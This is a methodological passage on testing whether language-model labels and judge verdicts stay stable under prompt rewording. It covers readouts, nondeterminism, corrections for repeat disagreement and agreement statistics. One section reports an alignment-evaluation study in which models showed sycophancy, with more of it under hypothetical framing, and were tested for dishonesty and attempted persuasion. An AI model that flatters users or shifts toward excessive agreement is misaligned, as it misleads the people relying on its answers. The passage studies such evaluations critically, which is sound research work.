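A second language model can read the reply and return the label it expresses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to extract the option letter and falls back on pattern matching. On the opinion questions, Wang and colleagues recovered the right choice from 55% of replies by matching strings and from 99% with a model they had trained on about 1,000 labelled examples. Without that training, the same kind of model recovered it from only 35%, so the interpreting model needs testing too.

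An interpreter can create a false flip by labeling the reply "around $50,000, perhaps slightly more" as "above" once and as unclear the next time. It can also hide a real flip if it solves the task itself instead of reading the reply. For example, if it is given the information that the person is 60 and has a master's degree, it may return "above" for two vague replies that lean in opposite directions. For the income question, the interpreter needs only the reply and the permitted labels.

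### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of the readout?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers read the answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and three required free answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates. The researchers scored most replies both with a conventional method and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

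On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional method compared the likelihoods of the options. With that method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, and the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

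Under the worst template, the likelihoods gave an accuracy of 0.25, the same as guessing among four options, yet the judge found that Gemma answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The likelihoods were therefore almost no guide to the model's written answer. The templates partly explain the gap, since eight label the options with letters and four with numbers, and some request a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction does not start with a label. On MATH, where the conventional method could recognise equivalent expressions, its rankings were about as stable as the judge's, which shows that a good set of rules can work as well as a model.

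This is strong evidence that a poor readout can produce large swings in accuracy, but much weaker evidence that the answers themselves stayed the same. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The replies were either all correct or all wrong on 73% of the 300 questions, but on the other 27%, about 80 questions, correctness depended on the template.

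| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond, where correctness changed on 24 of 50 questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma's accuracy barely moved, correctness changed on 7 of the 50 sampled questions. Accuracy can hide such changes because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. However, agreement across twelve templates is a demanding standard, since a question fails it if just one reply differs from the rest. Some changes may also be marking errors, particularly on NarrativeQA,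 where the students agreed least.

Checking only whether answers are correct also misses some changes. If the right option is A, a model that switches from B to D is wrong both times, and the judge records no change. The 27% therefore probably understates how often the answers changed, especially on hard tests where models are often wrong. With only two labels, a model can't switch between wrong labels, but the judge would still miss a switch from a wrong label to a refusal. A test of consistency should have the interpreter identify which label the reply expresses, without showing it the correct answer.

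### Replies without a permitted label

Rewording a prompt can make a model stop answering in the requested format. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) took 150 queries covering four types of task and wrote five variants of each, changing the vocabulary or syntax or expanding the text. They tested five compact models from 2025 at temperature 0. Where the original asked for a bare label or a single option, the reworded prompt often produced conversational prose. About 22% of these replies contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted this better than the choice of model.

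The 78% does not measure how often the model changed its answer, because a whole-word search for "positive" would miss a reply like "This customer is delighted", which expresses a positive sentiment. The two percentages also add up to 100, with no separate category for replies that give a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include ordinary errors. The result still shows how badly an exact-match readout can fail when only the wording changes.

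Researchers differ in how they handle replies without a readable label. Cook and Song count them as wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them. *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random answer when the model gives none. It also describes a fallback in the usual scoring of the MMLU-Pro benchmark that takes the last isolated capital letter from A to J, so "I cannot determine this" counts as option I.

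These choices can largely determine the result. Suppose a model labels all 100 cases under one variant, but under another it labels 85 (four of them differently), refuses ten and gives five unreadable replies.

| Treatment of the 15 replies without a label | Reported flips |
|---|---|
| Exclude the cases | 4 of 85 (4.7%) |
| Substitute one of the two labels at random | 11.5 of 100 on average (11.5%) |
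| Count every one as a changed answer | 19 of 100 (19%) |

It is clearer to report the four flips, ten changes to a refusal and five unreadable replies separately. A refusal is a real change in the model's response, but an unreadable reply may contain the same answer as before. Excluding both is risky if the model tends to refuse difficult cases, since those may also be the most likely to flip. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly gives abstentions their own category when it measures consistency.

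Refusals also need to be detected carefully. In a sample that Abbas and colleagues checked by hand, a list of refusal phrases found only a third of the refusals to harmful requests. They had deliberately included known failures in the sample, and the list found 60% of the other refusals. Some refusals used a curly apostrophe that the list did not contain, and others came after the first 200 characters, where the search stopped. A paraphrase that only makes the model's introductions longer could therefore seem to reduce refusals.

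### Choosing a readout and checking it

The best way to read the model's answer depends on the purpose of the test. If a hospital's software acts on a JSON field, the test should use that software's parser and count malformed JSON as a failure, even when the label inside it is correct. To find out whether the model's answer changed, it is better to request a short written answer with the full label, use the same words for that request in every variant, and save the complete output. A strict program can read most replies, and an interpreter can then classify each of the rest as one of the permitted labels, "refusal", or "unclear". Label probabilities are suitable only if the model starts its reply with a label under every variant, which the experimenter can check by generating some full replies.

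A sample of output pairs should then go through a second readout, with a person settling any disagreements between the two readouts. The sample has to include pairs that appeared to agree, because the main readout may have missed flips among them. Suppose the main readout reports 200 flips among 2,000 pairs. If 60 of 100 sampled flips are real, and 2 of 100 sampled agreements turn out to be flips, the best estimate is 200 × 0.60 + 1,800 × 0.02 = 156 flips. The experimenter should also compare error rates across variants. If most of the errors come from one template, the readout needs fixing before that template's flips count as evidence about the model.

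## Separating the effect of wording from the model's own randomness

If an experimenter runs each variant once and the labels differ, rerunning the first variant might also have produced a different label. A test of wording therefore also has to measure how often the label changes when the prompt stays the same.

### Why the identical prompt can give different answers

Repeated runs differ at temperatures above zero because the model samples tokens at random. Answers sometimes change even at temperature 0, because token scores can vary slightly between runs.

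Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0, because 0.1 is so small compared with 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1.

A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they change the output when the two best tokens have almost the same score.

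Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the server's code with a version that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this code took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original code. Only someone who runs their own server can make this change.

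*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that output can vary even when requests are sent one at a time rather than in batches, because stored calculations are reused when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Prompts made from the same template often share their opening, so this reuse could easily affect a wording test.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a significant effect on token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but little effect on those close to 0 or 1. Chance is therefore most likely to flip the uncertain cases near the decision boundary, where a change of wording is also most likely to matter. If the model reasons before answering, one different word early in its reasoning can also change its conclusion.

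### Five hundred legal questions, twenty times each

This variation can be large enough to be mistaken for a strong effect of wording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, with the names changed. Each model then decided each case 20 times at temperature 0, choosing which of the two parties should win.

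| Model | Questions on which the 20 answers were not all the same |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) |

Even if paraphrasing had no effect, testing each question with 20 paraphrases, run once each, would have made Gemini appear to change its answer with the wording on about half of the questions.

A question counts as unstable if even one answer differs, so these percentages would rise with more runs. They are also a poor guide to how often two runs disagree. Two runs picked at random agree 90% of the time if the answers split 19 to 1, but only 56% of the time if they split 14 to 6. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers.

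The questions were deliberately difficult, and the models are now old. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found that they weighed the same arguments differently and that none of the analysis was unsound. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though this is more than the 11.5 or so expected by chance. Instability therefore depends mostly on the combination of model and question, so repeated runs of one model can't be used to correct the results of another.

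### Crossing cases, variants and repeats

In a crossed design, the model answers every case under every variant several times. The repeats show how much the answers vary without any rewording. With the 1,920 income cases and 50 variants that Mayne and colleagues used, running each combination twice would take 192,000 predictions.

If each wording is run only once, the analysis attributes all of the variation to wording, including any that comes from the model's own randomness. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single sample per prompt can therefore exaggerate the prompt's effect. For a similar reason, *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of how much prompts contribute to the variation in scores as an upper bound.

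The experimenter should run the combinations in random order. If all runs of one variant take place at night and all runs of another during the day, a difference in server load could look like an effect of wording. The experimenter should also make sure the software sends every repeat to the model instead of returning a saved reply, since saved replies would make repeat agreement look perfect.

### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

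For a yes/no task, let *p*ᵥ be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a particular case under variant *v*. Two independent runs of that variant agree if both give "yes" or both give "no", so the expected repeat agreement is

*r*ᵥ = *p*ᵥ² + (1 − *p*ᵥ)².

If the second run uses another variant, *w*, the expected cross-wording agreement is

*c* = *p*ᵥ*p*_w + (1 − *p*ᵥ)(1 − *p*_w).

Taking the average of the two repeat agreements and subtracting the cross-wording agreement gives

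(*r*ᵥ + *r*_w)/2 − *c* = (*p*ᵥ − *p*_w)².

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one variant and 0.6 under the other. Repeat agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for the first and 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the second, an average of 0.67. Cross-wording agreement is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The gap is 0.09, the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. Someone who measured only cross-wording agreement would report disagreement in 42% of comparisons, although repeating the same wording would produce 33% disagreement on average.

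With more than two variants, one averages over all pairs of different variants. For any set of numbers, the average squared difference between distinct pairs is twice the sample variance, *s*² = Σ(*p*ᵥ − *p̄*)²/(*V* − 1), where *V* is the number of variants and *p̄* is their average probability. Therefore:

mean repeat agreement − mean cross-wording agreement = 2*s*².

In the example, *p̄* is 0.75 and the sample variance is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, which is half of 0.09. One repeats this calculation for each case and then averages the gaps over all cases, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall share of "yes" answers.

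The gap measures changes in probability, which aren't the same as movements of the boundary. In the example, "yes" is the more common answer under both variants, so the boundary hasn't crossed this case. If the probabilities of "yes" were 0.52 and 0.48, the more common answer would change, but the gap would be only 0.0016.

Correcting for a model's own randomness can change which model looks least stable. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models judge whether AI agents' actions were safe under a written policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They ran the original prompt three times at temperature 0.

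| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Disagreement after rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8 points |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash look about equally sensitive to rewording, but they differ once we subtract the disagreement between identical runs. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the table, rewording the prompt caused no more disagreement than running the same prompt again.

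A negative difference can arise by chance or from comparing a majority vote with a single run. If the probability of "yes" is 0.7 under both wordings, two single runs agree 58% of the time, but a majority of three runs agrees with a single run 61% of the time. Weng and colleagues used the majority of the three reruns as the reference verdict for each case, which may have made their differences slightly too small. Both kinds of agreement should be measured between single runs.

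### JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied this correction on a larger scale with *JudgeSense*, whose templates they had audited for equivalent structure. The benchmark has 250 items each for factuality, coherence and relevance, and 130 for preferences between two responses. They tested 25 judges through six providers. They gave each judge every item in two wordings and ran each wording twice. The temperature was 0 for all judges except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't support that setting.

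Bellibatlu and colleagues' Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items that receive the same verdict under both wordings. Their main result is this score minus repeat agreement. For two labels, the expected value of this difference is −(*p*ᵥ − *p*_w)² averaged over items, so it can't be positive and is zero only if the wordings never change the probabilities. They conclude that showing the difference is below zero proves little. Instead, they tested whether rewording lowered agreement by more than two percentage points, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

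| Task | Agreement lost to rewording | 95% interval, allowing for related judges | 95% interval, same judges with other source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 18.1 points | 11.4 to 24.8 | 16.7 to 19.1 |
| Factuality | 5.7 points | 2.9 to 8.5 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| Preference | 4.5 points | 1.6 to 7.4 | 4.0 to 6.6 |
| Relevance | 3.4 points | 1.0 to 5.8 | 3.0 to 4.6 |

The wider intervals follow from the published standard errors. The narrower ones come from a separate analysis with slightly different averages, including 5.2 points for preference.

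Coherence is the only task with a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. Merging the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so most of the difference between coherence and the other tasks comes from the scale.

### Why low repeat agreement hides the effect of wording

On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating to 66.8% of items under both wordings, and DeepSeek V4 Flash to 61.6%. Llama always repeated its rating when given an identical prompt, so rewording lowered its agreement by 33.2 points. DeepSeek repeated its rating only 67.0% of the time, so rewording lowered its agreement by 5.4 points. DeepSeek's randomness may hide the effect of rewording, so the smaller drop doesn't show that it is much less sensitive to wording.

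Suppose a judge always says "yes" under one wording and "no" under the other. The probabilities of "yes" are 1 and 0, and the gap between repeat agreement and cross-wording agreement is 1. If random variation then reverses 20% of the judge's answers, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, repeat agreement falls to 0.68, and cross-wording agreement rises to 0.32. The gap shrinks to 0.36, although the wording has the same influence as before. Subtraction removes the disagreement that randomness adds, but the resulting gap still understates the wording's effect.

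For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task with an estimate. They chose this cut-off after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect. The cut-off also affects the averages, because repeat agreement is part of the result. Without it, the loss on coherence is 15.8 points instead of 18.1, while the other tasks change by at most half a point. It seems best to publish both kinds of agreement for every judge, including the excluded ones, because users of a noisy judge are affected by all of its disagreement, whatever the cause.

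### Which claims fail when related judges count as related

Eight companies trained the 25 judges, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so if all seven Qwen models react badly to the same phrase, that is weaker evidence about language models in general than if seven unrelated models did. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore clustered the standard errors by company, which made them 1.4 to 1.6 times larger.

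If we treat the judges as independent, the loss exceeds two points on all four tasks. After clustering, this holds only for coherence and factuality. Rewording still appears to reduce agreement on preference and relevance, but the evidence doesn't establish that the loss exceeds the chosen two-point threshold.

In an earlier version of the study, Bellibatlu and colleagues used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The three judges had similar results because they were closely related. With 25 judges, the differences between judges are about as large as the differences between tasks, and the researchers have withdrawn the claim. The new set still has no OpenAI models, so the study doesn't show how those behave.

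### The same judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The items and templates were the same, but the harness sent them in batches of 50 and didn't let the researchers set the temperature.

| Task and method | Cross-wording agreement | Repeat agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
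| Factuality, direct | 95.6% | 100.0% | 4.4 points |
| Factuality, harness | 90.0% | 91.0% | 1.0 point |
| Coherence, direct | 79.2% | 99.8% | 20.6 points |
| Coherence, harness | 56.0% | 68.4% | 12.4 points |

Haiku's verdicts agreed less often in the harness on both tasks, but the corrected result makes it look more stable there because repeat agreement fell further than cross-wording agreement. The experiment can't show whether the batches, the temperature or something else caused this, so anyone who plans to use a judge inside a harness should test it there.

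### Testing alignment evaluations with few prompts

Repeating prompts doesn't make up for a small number of cases. In July 2026, participants in ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, spent five days studying whether rewording changes the results of alignment evaluations, which test models for undesirable behaviour. They ran 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of honesty, attempted persuasion and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt. Each model answered each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

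The results were noisy. Larger changes to the prompt did not consistently have larger effects, and more capable models were not consistently more stable. In the sycophancy test, almost all models changed more between variations of the prompt than between repeats of the original. Most models did so in the other two tests, but the pattern was less clear. Such a comparison is fair only if both sides use the same number of runs, because an average of four runs varies more than an average of 20.

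Four repeats can reveal only a very large change in one model's response to one variation. If a model attempts persuasion half the time, the standard error of the difference between 20 original runs and four runs of a variation is √(0.25/20 + 0.25/4) = 0.27, so a change must exceed about 54 percentage points to be significant at the 95% level. Averaging over two base prompts lowers this to about 38 points. The study could detect smaller effects only by combining models or variations. Each test also included 364 model-variation comparisons, about 18 of which would look significant by chance alone.

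The clearest result was that hypothetical framing increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, although the older Llama models largely account for that pattern. Asking what a model would say in an imagined situation may change the task, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

The main limitation is that the study used only seven base prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. More repeats would show more precisely how a model responds to those prompts, but not whether it responds in the same way to others. If every variation ran on every base prompt, each model gave 7 × (20 + 26 × 4) = 868 answers. The same number of answers would cover 62 base prompts, each run twice in its original wording and twice in each of six variations. That design would give less information about each kind of variation but much more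 about whether the effects are general.

### Choosing the numbers of repeats and variants

The best division of a fixed budget depends on what the experimenter wants to know. To estimate the average gap between repeat and cross-wording agreement, each variant needs at least two runs. With 12 runs per case, the options include:

| Variants | Runs of each | Pairs with the same wording | Pairs with different wordings |
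|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 66 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 48 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 36 |

Running twelve variants once each doesn't measure repeat agreement. Six variants with two runs each are usually a good choice, because they give six pairs of repeat runs per case, or 6,000 over 1,000 cases, and six wordings are more representative than two or three. Weng and colleagues found that using six reruns instead of three changed their estimates of repeat disagreement by at most 0.4 percentage points and their corrected results by at most 0.8. If running every case twice is impractical, one can repeat a random sample of the cases. Repeating only the cases that flipped would underestimate repeat agreement, because those cases tend to be the least stable.

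Finding the model's usual answer to each case takes many more repeats. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges compare each pair of responses 50 times at temperature 1. A single run matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases on average. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not always enough for 95%. It makes sense to run every case a few times first and add more runs only where the answers are divided.

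If the aim is an overall figure, such as the share of people the model labels as high earners, repeats are much less useful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of such an average. For one model at one temperature, it simplifies to

variance = *A*/*N* + *B*/*V* + *C*/(*NV*) + *D*/(*NVR*),

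where *N*, *V* and *R* are the numbers of cases, variants and repeats. *A* is the variance between cases, *B* the variance between variants, *C* the variance from cases responding differently to the variants, and *D* the variance between repeats. The total number of runs is *NVR*, so under a fixed budget the last term doesn't change. More repeats mean fewer cases or variants, which increases the other terms. The formula also shows that adding cases can't reduce *B*/*V*, so a study with one prompt will never average out the peculiarities of that prompt.

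*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports that repeated scores on the same task in a coding benchmark have a correlation of 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. At 0.59, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of the average score by only 23%, since √0.59 is 0.77. At 0.95, the reduction would be under 3%.

Messing used MMLU to compare ways of dividing model runs among questions, prompt variants and repeats. Running one prompt three times per question gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added questions first, then prompt variants once the questions ran out. That plan relied on a 30-question pilot to estimate how much variance came from each source. The best allocation differs between tasks, so a pilot is worth running. For the income question, the pilot could use 50 cases, including some near the expected boundary, with six variants and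 three runs of each, which takes 900 predictions.

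## Measuring whether class labels stay the same

The labels form a table with a row for each case and a column for each prompt variant. Many measures reduce this table to a single number, and the same labels can look stable by one measure and very unstable by another. Some of the disagreement between variants may come from the model's own randomness, so any measure needs the comparison with repeat agreement described in the previous section.

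### Agreement, unanimity and accuracy

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of variants that give a case the same label, averaged over all cases. If *V* variants label a case and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, the pairwise agreement for that case is

*P* = Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*V*(*V* − 1)).

For example, if four of five variants yield the label "above" and one yields "below", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so *P* is 0.6. The unanimity rate is stricter, since it counts only cases that receive the same label under every variant. The other cases make up the contested region.

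Many studies report neither figure. They give the accuracy under each variant, often with the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. But flips in opposite directions cancel out, as in this example with four cases (A to D) and four variants:

| Variant | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D | 50% |
| 2 | C, D | A, B | 50% |
| 3 | A, C | B, D | 50% |
| 4 | B, D | A, C | 50% |

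The spread in accuracy is zero, yet the model gets each case right under two of the four variants and wrong under the other two. The unanimity rate is 0%, and with two possible labels the pairwise agreement is one third. A change in accuracy gives only a minimum for the share of labels that changed. If accuracy falls by 8 points, at least 8% of the labels have changed, but the true share could be much larger.

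The unanimity rate has a different weakness because it depends on the number of variants. Suppose a model has a usual answer to each case, and each variant independently has a 2% chance of getting a different answer. The chance that all 50 variants get the usual answer is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Number of variants | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous cases | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |

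Pairwise agreement is 96% in every column. The share of unanimous cases is very different if the departures are concentrated in a few cases. If 96% of cases never change and the other 4% split evenly, the average departure rate is still 2%, but about 96% of cases remain unanimous over 50 variants. Reporting both measures helps distinguish scattered flips from a narrow contested region like the one Mayne and colleagues found on the income question.

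To compare studies with different numbers of variants, one can calculate the probability that *m* variants drawn at random from the full set would all receive the same label. For a case with *V* variants, of which *n*ₖ receive label *k*, this probability is Σ C(*n*ₖ, *m*) / C(*V*, *m*), where the sum is over labels and C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. Setting *m* to 2 gives pairwise agreement, and setting it to *V* gives unanimity. A case that splits 49 to 1 over 50 variants would look unanimous in 80% of tests with ten variants.

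### Agreement by chance

High agreement is weak evidence of consistency if the model gives nearly every case the same answer. Suppose it answers "yes" to 90% of cases under each of two wordings, but its answers under one wording are independent of its answers under the other. The answers would still match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two human raters, corrects for this:

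κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, as in the example above. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters, which here are variants. It uses the average pairwise agreement as *P*ₒ and Σ *p*ₖ² as *P*ₑ, where *p*ₖ is label *k*'s share of the whole table. In the four-case example, each of the two labels fills half the table, so *P*ₑ is 0.5 and kappa is −0.33, which is worse than chance.

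Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Two wordings that agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of 0.80 if each produces "yes" half the time, but only 0.44 if each produces "yes" 90% of the time. If every answer is "yes", kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. On a rating scale, ordinary kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. For these reasons, it is best to report kappa with raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

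### Measures designed for prompts

In 2024, three groups of researchers proposed measures specifically for rewording. Errica and colleagues defined a pair of them, sensitivity and consistency. Sensitivity is the entropy of a case's labels across variants, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

*S* = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ / log *K*,

where *q*ₖ is the share of variants that choose label *k* and *K* is the number of possible labels. With two labels, a 49-to-1 split has a sensitivity of 0.14 and an even split has a sensitivity of 1, whereas the unanimity rate treats the two alike.

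Their consistency measure compares two cases, *x* and *x*′, that have the same correct label. It equals 1 − ½ Σ |*q*ₖ(*x*) − *q*ₖ(*x*′)|, averaged over such pairs. The name is misleading here because a model can have perfect consistency even if its labels often change between variants. If 60% of variants produce the label "above" for every high earner, consistency is 1 but sensitivity is 0.97. The measure is more useful for finding cases that the model treats differently from others in their class.

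The Prompt Sensitivity Index (POSIX), by Chatterjee and colleagues, uses probabilities instead of labels. It measures how much the log probability of the model's response to one variant changes when the model is given another variant, divides the absolute change by the number of tokens in the response, and averages over all ordered pairs of variants. This works for free text and can detect a shift before any label flips. However, the index can be lower for a label that flips than for one that stays the same. If the probability of "above" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same and the index is 0.50, but if it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label flips and the index is only 0.04. POSIX also requires token probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models.

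PromptSensiScore, by Zhuo and colleagues, is the average absolute difference in score between two variants on the same case. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, it is the share of pairs in which only one variant leads to the right answer. It therefore does not count a change from one wrong answer to another.

For the four-case example, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Result | Main thing it misses |
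|---|---|---|
| Spread of accuracy | 0 | flips that cancel out |
| Unanimity rate | 0% | whether one variant dissents or half of them do |
| Pairwise agreement | 33% | agreement that comes from a very common label |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.33 | how far a rating moves |
| Sensitivity (Errica) | 1 | a fixed preference for one label |
| Consistency (Errica) | 1 | instability that all cases in a class share |
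| PromptSensiScore | 0.67 | changes between wrong answers |

A researcher who publishes the full table of labels and the correct answers lets others calculate all seven.

### What Prompt Lottery measured

Subasic and colleagues' Prompt Lottery study of language-model judges tested five models with five prompts on 33 pairings of a dataset and a judging task, for a total of 825 conditions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Some tasks required a yes or no, and others a rating from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10.

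To measure how stable the judges were without rewording, the researchers ran fixed prompts five times on 100 samples per model, at a temperature close to zero. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. It fell to 0.39 with the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7.

The study gives two figures for reworded prompts, 0.40 and 0.24. The 0.40 is the average, over models and tasks, of a table showing each model's agreement with itself across the five wordings of a task. The study uses the 0.24 in its headline comparison but never defines it. The caption of the accompanying chart suggests that it pools the labels from different models as well as different wordings. It can't be an average of the same table, because the study also gives pooled values of 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the others, while the four yes/no tasks in the table average 0.34.

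If that reading is right, the 0.24 includes disagreement between models such as GPT-4o and Llama, which would exist even if wording had no effect. The fair comparison with the fixed-prompt baseline is then a fall from 0.89 to 0.40, which is still large and about the same as the effect of raising the temperature to 0.7.

For the human baseline, ten professional annotators rated 650 examples using the same reworded instructions, with at least three people per example. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. Disagreement between people lowers this figure, so it should be an easier standard for a model compared only with itself than one person's consistency would be. The figure is also hard to interpret because Subasic and colleagues say they normalised the human results to a scale from 0 to 1 but don't explain how. If they rescaled from the usual range of −1 to 1, 0.80 would correspond to an ordinary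 kappa of 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was only 0.63 for the same ratings. The fixed-prompt baseline is therefore more reliable than the human one.

Agreement across wordings varied greatly between tasks and models:

| What the model judges | Answers | Average kappa | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | GPT-4o 0.55, Kimi 0.90 |
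| Whether an answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | Qwen 0.20, GPT-oss 0.85 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | yes/no | 0.39 | GPT-oss 0.15, Kimi 0.55 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | yes/no | 0.31 | Kimi 0.15, GPT-oss 0.60 |
| Overall quality of a response | 1–10 | 0.28 | Llama 0.20, Qwen 0.42 |

Labels on the yes/no tasks may flip infrequently despite the low kappa values. On those tasks, the original prompt gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. If each wording independently gave the usual answer at that rate, any two wordings would agree about 90% of the time. That is compatible with a kappa of 0.34 if roughly 92% of all labels are the same, which is plausible for a question such as whether a reply is understandable. On the rating scales, the original prompt matched a majority in only 44% of cases, so labels there did change often, although some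 changes may be only one point.

The prompts for overall quality also differ in content. One lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria. Another lists coherence, informativeness and how well the response meets the user's needs, and a third emphasizes accuracy and completeness. An imaginative but incomplete response could deserve different ratings under these prompts. The five prompts about supporting evidence all use the same criterion, which is whether the evidence contains or implies the information in the answer. The task with the highest kappa also had more closely equivalent prompts, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.28 can't be due only to how subjective the tasks are.

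Unstable labels did not always produce unstable rankings. Using the quality prompts, one judge ranked four models in the same order on a set of everyday dialogues under all five wordings. On correctness, which had a higher kappa overall, rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. Changes to individual ratings can cancel out when ratings are averaged over 100 examples, but a few flips are enough to reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

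### Results from other tasks

Studies of other tasks mostly use different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

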